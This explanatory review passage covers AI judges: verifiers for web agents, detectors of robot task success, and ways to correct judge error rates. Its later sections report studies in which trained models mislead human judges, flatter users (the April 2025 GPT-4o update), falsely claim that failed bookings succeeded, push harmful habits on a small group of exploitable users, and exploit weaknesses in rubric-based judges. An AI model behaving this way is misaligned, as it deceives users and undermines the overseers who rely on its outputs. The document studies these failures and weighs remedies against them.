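On the Microsoft labels, the newer model, GPT-5.2, improved WebVoyager by 7.5 points, and switching from WebVoyager to the Universal Verifier added another 10.5. On the Browserbase labels, the newer model added 13 points and the switch added only 3.5, even though those labels probably favor the verifier. The newer model clearly made both older judges stricter, but WebJudge got slightly worse because it rejected many more real successes.

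Some of the Universal Verifier's advantage may come from having more information rather than from its procedure. It is given the actions, the screenshots and the final answer, while each of the older judges lacks one of these. Rosset and colleagues didn't test this by giving GPT-5.2 all three and asking only for a verdict.

The simple judge for Android apps comes close to that missing test, since it is given the actions and plenty of screenshots. It did at least as well as the elaborate methods, and it beat WebJudge by 3.1 points with about a twentieth of the tokens. Across all six methods, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model 21%. But most of the method's share came from two weak methods. Without them, the method explained 11% and the model 49%. A poor method can therefore make a good model judge badly, but once a judge is given enough of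 the attempt, a better model seems to help more than extra steps.

This may not hold for long web tasks, which the Universal Verifier was built for. Its designers needed 32 rounds of changes to raise its kappa from near zero to about 0.7 on the Microsoft labels, and they credit the rubrics with roughly half of the gain. WebVoyager's much simpler procedure reached 0.43 on the same labels with GPT-5.2, which is a fairer baseline than the near-zero score of an unfinished verifier. The Universal Verifier's kappa also varied by chance, from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts.

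The best-supported explanation for the improvement since 2025 is that newer models mark far fewer failed attempts as successful. Procedures seem to help mainly by showing the model the right evidence and telling it what counts as success. The Universal Verifier's extra steps may help further, but the evidence for this is strong only on the attempts its designers used to develop it. The 2026 studies didn't use AgentRewardBench's attempts, so we can't tell from them how far a current judge would exceed the 70% precision found there. Running current models on those 1,302 trajectories, with both a plain prompt and the full procedure, would measure this directly.

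## Can a model see whether a robot succeeded?

A robot's attempt leaves only camera images, and the gripper may hide the spot that matters, whereas a screenshot shows exactly what the software displayed. To judge an attempt, a vision-language model gets the instruction and a series of frames, then answers whether the robot succeeded. Developers use the answer to score the robot, reward it during training or choose which recordings to train on, though the model's own perception may need correcting first. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of checking robots for such purposes, from human judges to fixed rules.

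### Thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Developers usually test a judge on the same collection of recordings they built it for. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tested judges more widely, on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. The tasks include kitchen chores, moving items between bins and fitting parts into an assembly board. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and researchers had staged or constructed most of the others. Navasardyan and colleagues kept each source's labels, but they inspected about a quarter of the clips by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

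The 13 detectors tested were six general-purpose models, two trained for robot work in general, and five trained specifically to detect failures. The best was Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, with an average balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows the averages of five detectors and their scores on four of the sources.

| Detector | Average | RoboFAC (staged failures) | PhAIL (bin picking) | RoboArena | REASSEMBLE (assembly) |
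|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 90% | 89% | 72% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75% | 95% | 67% | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 85% | 67% | 73% | 54% |
| Guardian, trained for failures | 63% | 70% | 50% | 57% | 53% |
| RoboReward-8B, trained for failures | 62% | 82% | 70% | 69% | 50% |

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detection is nearly perfect when success shows in how an object moved, and close to chance when it depends on contact. A cup on the wrong shelf is easy to see, but a peg that stops just short of the bottom of its hole looks almost the same as one that is fully in. The 95% and 60% scores fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't sort the clips by the kind of evidence they required, and they describe the contrast as their reading of the examples they examined. The sources also differ in robots, cameras and labels. There were only 124 assembly clips, so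 the 60% score is compatible with a true figure from about 51% to 69%.

Training a model specifically to detect failures didn't help it on unfamiliar recordings. All five models trained this way scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. They also scored below the models they had started from, although two of them dropped by less than half a point. The clearest example is Guardian, which scored 74% and 85% on the two sources its developers had built, compared with 58% and 56% for its starting model. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 60% and its starting model averaged 64%.

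Another specialist, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But failures made up 79.7% of its developers' test set, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes from its developers' collection, it labeled all the failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the successes as failures.

### A bias towards success, and its opposite

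To find out why detectors go wrong, Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemma 4 wrote before its verdicts. Gemma often identified the crucial uncertainty but still gave a verdict of success. For a toy at the mouth of a drawer, it wrote, "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" and never answered the question. It seemed to default to success unless failure was proven. In other cases, it described things that weren't there. When one robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, leaving the bowl empty, Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it.

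The researchers present these as observations without a count, and their published data suggest that the bias doesn't hold overall for the verdicts of Gemma, the model whose reasoning they read. For each pair of detectors, they divided the number of clips both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. RoboFAC-7B calls almost everything a failure, so it wrongly rejects nearly all the successes in the benchmark and makes few other errors. A detector whose errors overlap heavily with RoboFAC-7B's must therefore also reject many successes. That overlap was 11% for Gemini and 28% for Gemma. Combined with the detectors' overall scores, these figures imply that Gemini leaned towards success, passing roughly 36% of the failures and rejecting 16% of the successes, while Gemma leaned towards failure, passing about 15% of the failures and rejecting a third of the successes.

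Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, also found that a model judge reported too many failures. They built a model that generates video of what a robot would do, and used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to judge whether the robot in the video succeeded. To check the judge, they gave it 32 frames from each of 100 real attempts in RoboArena, the project in which evaluators compare robots at several institutions. Its verdict matched the evaluator's label on 78 attempts. It correctly labelled 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes, so it would have reported a success rate of 38% instead of 50%.

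The prompt may explain part of this, because it told GPT-5 to answer "success" only if the robot had fully completed the task as described. Wu and Gao also describe disagreements in which a person gave credit for a partial attempt and the model didn't. As with judges of computer agents, whether a judge errs toward success or failure depends on the model, and probably on its instructions too.

Gemma's wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464, so too little reasoning on hard clips can't explain the errors. This doesn't show that extra reasoning is useless, since a hard clip could lead to both longer reasoning and a mistake. To test whether it helps, researchers would have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same clips. It probably wouldn't help much, because reasoning builds on the model's initial reading of the clip. If that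 reading wrongly places the apple in the bowl when it is on the floor, more reasoning won't correct it.

### Cropping the picture

The detail that shows whether a robot succeeded, such as whether the gripper has closed on something, often fills only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore tried cropping the images. They gave Gemini four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and it drew a box around the area where that detail should appear. A program cropped the images from fixed cameras to that box and left those from moving cameras whole. Gemini then judged the attempt as before.

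Cropping raised the model's average score from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 right ones wrong. The largest gain was 10.7 points, on a simulated source, while four sources got worse, perhaps because the crop left out something useful. On assembly, the score rose only from 56.7% to 59.1%.

The gain seems to come from removing distractions rather than showing more detail. With Gemma as the judge and Gemini drawing the boxes, blacking out everything outside the box raised the average from 76.8% to 78.4%, nearly as much as cropping (78.7%). Enlarging the cropped image to the original size gave only 77.4%. Blacking out the background also took Gemma to 65.2% on assembly, so the 60% in the main test can be improved, though 65.2% is still a poor score for a judge.

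Combining models helped about as little. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 78% and cost about three times as much as the best single detector, which scored 76% in that comparison.

### RoboJev: 95% on a familiar robot

A month later, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a detector trained on 52,598 recordings. The detector receives ten frames from the main camera and, where available, the last frame from each of the others. The 95.2% comes from 268 attempts with the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appeared in the training data. The test recordings came from separate sessions, but some were made in the same surroundings as the training recordings.

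Chen also tested RoboJev on 459 attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera setup that were not in its robot training data. The table compares RoboJev with the model it started from, which saw the same images, and with four general-purpose models from 2026, which saw only four frames each. The middle column covers the 80 SO-101 attempts at two tasks that RoboJev had never trained on. All figures are balanced accuracy.

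| Judge, October 2026 | SO-101, all 268 | SO-101, two new tasks | Unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| Its starting model | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 88.8% | 74.4% |

RoboJev's results are compatible with FailBench's. Training added seven points on the familiar robot, just as it had helped Guardian on its home sources. At unseen laboratories, RoboJev scored 78.2%, slightly below its starting model and close to the best average in FailBench. A developer who can label recordings of one type of robot may therefore be able to train a good judge for it, but can't expect that judge to work as well in another laboratory.

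The familiar setting was also easier for models without this training. All four general-purpose models scored above 91% on the SO-101 attempts, which came from ArmnetBench. FailBench also used clips from ArmnetBench, and its best detector scored 78% on them. The gap is probably due in part to newer models, but the clips also differed. FailBench used attempts by only the most successful of the collection's seven robot policies, and that policy's failures may be closer to success than those of weaker policies. The newer models scored 74% to 79% at unseen laboratories, so this comparison doesn't show that they have solved the problem. Seeing only four frames may have lowered their scores there slightly. RoboJev's starting model scored two points higher at those laboratories with ten frames, although the wording of its prompt also changed.

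The test was also not entirely blind, because Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the detector. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled about a fifth of the training recordings, so RoboJev may have learned some of their mistakes.

### Reading the answer from probabilities

RoboJev doesn't write a verdict. The prompt ends where the answer should go, and the program reads how strongly the model favours each of two possible next words, "true" and "false". If z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw scores for these words, the probability of success is

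p = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₀/T))

where T adjusts how confident the result is. (RoboJev also adds a tiny constant to each score.) Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 30%, "false" 10%, and other words the rest. With T = 1, the probability of success is 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%. RoboJev uses T = 0.9, which raises it to 77%. A judgement takes about a quarter of a second on one high-end chip, or about 19 cents of computing per thousand attempts.

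The probability lets developers choose how strict the judge should be. For example, they might keep only attempts above 95% as training data and send those between 20% and 80% to a person. This works only if the probabilities are close to the actual success rates. RoboJev's probabilities differed from those rates by an average of 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 at unseen laboratories, where they were often too low. It still ranked attempts at those laboratories fairly well, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time (an AUROC of 0.89). So a cut-off of 50% may be wrong in a new laboratory even when the ranking is useful, and Chen recommends setting the cut-off with some locally labeled attempts.

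*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) estimates success from a model's word probabilities, without any robot training. The researchers observe that open models are bad at giving a number for how complete a task is, even when they seem to understand the video. They instead give the model a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and measure the probability that its next word is "True". On 150 successful attempts, this probability was typically about 19% with the correct instruction and 0.6% with an instruction from another task. The model clearly used the instruction, but a cut-off of 50% would have rejected most of the successes.

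Their success detector therefore looks at the change over the attempt. For longer and longer portions of the video, it calculates

m = log p(True) − log p(False)

and subtracts the average of the first three values from the average of the last three. If m rises from −2 to 1, the attempt gets 3 points. The method combines this with a similar comparison of "Yes" and "No" for the whole video. With the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, the AUROC was 0.965 on 279 attempts, compared with 0.930 for a detector trained on robot data. Chen and colleagues warn that the method is less reliable for precise alignment and small objects, the same kinds of evidence that caused trouble in FailBench.

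*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which compared 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The test used each evaluator's final score to pick the most complete of several attempts at the same task. TOPReward did worse than random choice, while GPT-6.1 Sol picked correctly at least three quarters of the time. TOPReward ran on a smaller Qwen model here, and the survey treats it as a measure of progress, whereas the 0.965 came from a score designed to detect success. Even so, a high AUROC on one collection of videos evidently doesn't guarantee a useful ranking on another.

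### What could a person tell from the same video?

Many of the labels in FailBench came from someone who was present when the robot attempted the task. In RoboArena, the evaluator ran the robot, and in ArmnetBench, an operator on site recorded the result. Someone who is present can look closer, hear a part click, or tug at it to see whether it holds. Annotators and model judges have only the video. Four of FailBench's sources also recorded sound or force, but the detectors didn't receive either.

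A low score can therefore mean that the model missed something visible or that the video didn't show it. Two of the 13 detectors nearly always answered "failure". The other 11 all got the same 59 clips wrong, and some of those clips may not show whether the robot succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues report no test of people on the FailBench clips, so it's unclear how far the 60% on assembly is below what a careful viewer could achieve. Their inspection of a quarter of the benchmark suggests that most labels looked plausible to a viewer, but the inspectors could see the labels, and the team doesn't report how many clips were replaced.

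Other studies suggest that viewers can't always tell what happened in a robot video. One person labeled 200 robot videos for Chen and marked 65 of them, almost a third, as unclear. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on this set covers only the other 135. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two annotators look for failures in each of 914 AI-generated robot videos. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 on clips longer than 80 seconds. *SafeStage* (2026), a test of robot safety in simulation, uses people's labels as a consistency check rather than as the physical truth, because brief contacts are hard to see on video.

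*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a study of simulated kitchens, suggests that missing evidence isn't the only problem. It compared automatic judges with human labels on 6,500 attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human label 86.1% of the time, while the simulator's own rules matched it only 69.1%. For example, the rules accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee machine because it was close enough to the dispenser.

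Many of the model's errors may have come from misjudging what success required. A model given only the instruction and the end of an attempt may require the robot to close a cabinet door that was open from the start. Lyu and colleagues have a much smaller model write the conditions for success before it sees the outcome. The model refines them using a picture of the starting scene and an AI-generated picture of a possible result. It then checks the conditions against 18 images from the end of the attempt, without the generated picture. With this procedure, the small model's agreement with people rose from 82.5% to 96.8%, so in these scenes the images usually contained enough evidence to reach the human verdict.

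The result is impressive, but it comes from the procedure's own designers and from simulated scenes with three camera views. Clear conditions can't help when no camera shows whether they were met. In the collection Liang and colleagues built for their survey, over a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. Chen's annotator could mark such a video as unclear, but none of the 27 evaluators in the survey could report that the view was insufficient. When a view showed nothing of the task, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress.

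## What happens when a system is trained to earn good judgements?

The error rates in the last few sections mostly come from judges rating systems that had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. Training a system on a judge's verdicts can raise the judge's error rate, even if the judge itself doesn't change.

### How convincing errors survive

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The judges pass every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, so 10 of the 60 answers they pass are wrong. Developers then train the model to answer in the ways that passed. If those 10 wrong answers passed because they were convincing, and the training works perfectly, the next 100 answers will have the same mix as those 60, with about 17 wrong.

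| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 83 |
| Wrong but convincing | 10 | 17 |
| Wrong and easy to spot | 40 | 0 |
| Answers the judges pass | 60 | 100 |
| Share of wrong answers the judges pass | 20% | 100% |
| Share of all verdicts that are mistaken | 10% | 17% |

Training has improved the model by removing the errors that the judges used to catch. The judges apply the same standards as before, but they can no longer find any of the model's remaining mistakes.

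On harder questions, the same process produces much less improvement. If the model starts with only two right answers out of 100, the judges pass those two and about 20 wrong ones. After training, the judges pass every answer, but only about 9% are right.

Careless mistakes by the judges do less damage. If the judges had passed the 10 wrong answers by accident, the model would have nothing convincing to copy. The judges would still catch 80% of the model's errors in the next round of training, and that round would raise its accuracy to 96%.

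*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score J for a response as

J = r + B + ε

where r is the response's true quality, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Training raises J, and it can do so through r or through B. Reward hacking is the name for gains that come from B.

### People judging a model before and after training

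*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model is trained to earn high scores from people or from a substitute that imitates them.

For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Reading answers were judged by 35 people and programs by 10. They saw answers to 250 questions for each task, from models before and after training. They didn't know which model had produced which answer.

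Collecting a human verdict for every training step would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. They trained one version of the reading model with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model trained on people's ratings of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

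| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row compares only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the rise can't be explained by the trained model failing different questions. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance.

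The students made more mistakes judging the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the extra mistakes.

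### A dispute about the reading task

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task and didn't compare judges of different ability. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify a more serious problem in the code. During training on the reading task, the software cut each story to about 480 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. The reading model was therefore in the same position as the model with two right answers out of 100, and could gain little except by sounding right.

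Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They tested only this reward and didn't repeat the human study.

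*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Some real judges do lack that time, but the 2024 paper didn't mention either choice and presented the setup as ordinary practice.

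The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect, but people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. The programming result is the better evidence, because the software cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

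According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much the clicks contributed.

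OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault that the same kind of click had probably encouraged. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it later said it had been wrong to favour the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

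OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The withdrawal shows that a company can miss this kind of fault in a very widely used product, but it wasn't an experiment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that when sycophancy grows during training, it is often unclear whether the cause is the reward, the training algorithm or their combination.

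### Treating some users differently

A user's messages can also reveal what kind of answer that user will reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used repeated rounds of KTO, a method that learns from single good and bad ratings.

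In one test, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had gone through. In another test, users talked about their problems, and 2% of them would approve if the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

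Averages hide harmful answers that only a few users get. If 2% of users get them, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful answers. The trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues used a model judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking test, the filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was less likely to catch.

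All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to please. The study shows that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers was enough in this simulation, but not how many real people would reward them. Paid annotators are somewhat safer from such targeting, because they usually judge conversations they took no part in, and the model has no clues about who they are.

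### Model judges as the training signal

Model judges have the same weakness, and researchers can measure it more closely because other judges can check every verdict. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, using a model judge's rubric score for each answer as the reward. Three stronger models from different companies, which took no part in the training, checked the judge's verdicts.

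At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the late progress with the weaker judge was therefore not real. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the outside judges on 83% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. An agreement rate of 83% is little evidence of how reliable a judge will remain as the answers adapt to it, though the rate might look acceptable for measurement.

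In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence when training a newer model. On medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and fell to about 28% by step 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were merely harsher, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they wouldn't have fallen while the training judge's kept rising.

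Developers can partly counter this by changing what earns a reward. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on a high score from the judge on any one of them. With the largest model, this raised the scores the stronger judge gave late in training by up to two points on medical questions and seven on science questions. The science scores still fell by at least 16 points from their peak.

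To predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit, it helps to know both how often the model produces each type of bad answer and how often the judge passes it (the false positive rate). Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied these two rates in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. The type with the highest product was the first to take over in all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, while the false positive rate alone picked the right type in only six. The researchers had planted the bad answers in the model beforehand because it rarely produced them by itself. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model had few right answers to be rewarded for.

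### Giving judges help

The most direct remedy is to help judges find errors they would otherwise miss, but a tool helps only if it exposes those errors. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs, yet the trained model still misled them more often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes included invented problems.

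*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared nine kinds of help for people judging whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. The comparison focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Without help, people were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement.

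Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When people saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly and didn't fall on the others.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice and were already more accurate on their own, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate.

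Another option is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, arguing for an answer that might be right or wrong, didn't improve it. But people had only two answers to choose from, and the percentages suggest that about 92 people judged debates, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which neither misled people nor helped them.

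Debate helped weaker model judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

These experiments tested judges on answers from models that weren't being trained on the judges' verdicts. A judge that does well in such a test might still become less accurate once a model adapts to it. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, and another in which the debating models learned to exploit the judge.

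### Waiting for the consequences

Judges can also wait to see the outcome before they rate a chatbot. A chatbot that makes a customer expect too much of a television still can't change what the television does. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation and another on judgements made after a simulated outcome, such as learning whether the product had the required feature. Language models played the customers during training.

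The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could return the product. The usefulness score is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirements, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for finding a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Usefulness | Regretted the purchase |
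|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Delayed verdicts | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the useful one.

This was easy in the shop, because each product either had the feature or didn't, and the answer was available immediately. The effects of medical advice or a software design may take years to appear and be hard to separate from those of other causes. Simulating them is faster, but the verdict then depends on how good the simulation is.

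### Judges kept out of training

If developers can't make the training judge reliable, they can still check it against a judge whose verdicts the model never trains on. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the stronger judge's scores would have shown developers that they should stop at about step 240, while the training judge's scores showed no reason to stop. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, but they needed it only every 20 steps. Developers also have to keep such a judge out of routine decisions, because if they use its scores to choose among hundreds of versions of a model, they will start to favour versions that exploit its mistakes.

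Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. This measure stopped improving within 100 training steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

A new judge with the same instructions can still miss the same problems as the old one. The three outside judges compared the original model's answers with those it gave after medical training with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to what an answer should include, and very little to what it should avoid, such as false statements. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less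 accurate.

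## How can human and model judgements be combined to measure success?

A developer who wants to know how often a system succeeds may have thousands of model verdicts but only a few hundred human ones. The model verdicts alone can give the wrong success rate, even when the model judge usually agrees with people.

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested language models on real questions about Korean fire-safety law that the National Fire Agency had already answered. GPT-4o graded its own answers as right or wrong by comparing them with the agency's, and two of the researchers also graded them.

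| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but its ratings would give a success rate of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from human ratings. The judge failed answers that people passed in 10.8% of cases and did the reverse in 0.9%, which accounts for the 9.9-point gap. If the same number of mistakes had been split evenly between the two kinds, there would be no gap. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out and changed the rate by only four points.

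According to Chae and colleagues, the legal judge was strict because it rejected some correct answers for leaving out detail and others for giving more detail than a short official answer. Its prompt asked for answers that were "sufficiently comprehensive", which may explain the first kind of rejection. The judge was grading its own model's answers, but any favouritism was too weak to outweigh this strictness.

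### Correcting for known error rates

The table gives two rates that describe the judge. Its sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of right answers it passes: 61.2 / 72.0, or 85.0%. Its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails: 27.1 / 28.0, or 96.8%. If a system's true success rate is θ, the judge will on average report

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

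Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the legal answers, the corrected rate is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818, or 72.0%. This must match the human rate, because the error rates came from the same answers. The correction is useful when the judge grades a second system that people haven't graded. If the judge passes 50% of that system's answers, the corrected rate is 0.468 / 0.818, or 57.2%.

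The judge also shrinks differences between systems, because its errors multiply the true difference by the denominator, 0.818. The corrected rates are 14.8 points apart, but the judge's own rates are 12.1 points apart. As long as its error rates are the same for both systems, the judge will still tend to rank them correctly.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The legal judge would overstate the success rate of a system that was right less than about 18% of the time and understate that of any better system.

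A corrected rate is also less certain than the raw rate. Suppose the 50% comes from 1,000 verdicts and the error rates come from 200 labeled answers by the first system. The raw rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues' formula, which includes the uncertainty in the error rates, gives the corrected rate a standard error of 3.1 points, for a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 63%.

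The correction can give impossible results when there are too few labels. The study of recommenders had only three labels for estimating specificity on one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge meant to flag defects in an agent's work flagged none in a batch where people confirmed 23. The formula then gives zero or less, because there is no signal to correct.

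### When the judge's errors differ between systems

The corrected rate of 57.2% is right only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. Suppose the second system writes longer answers, and the judge rejects more of its correct answers because they go beyond the official answer. If the judge's sensitivity on that system falls from 85% to 65%, an observed rate of 50% means the system was right 76% of the time. The second system would then be better than the first, although both the raw and the corrected rates put it far behind. The 51% to 63% interval would not contain the true rate, because it covers only sampling error.

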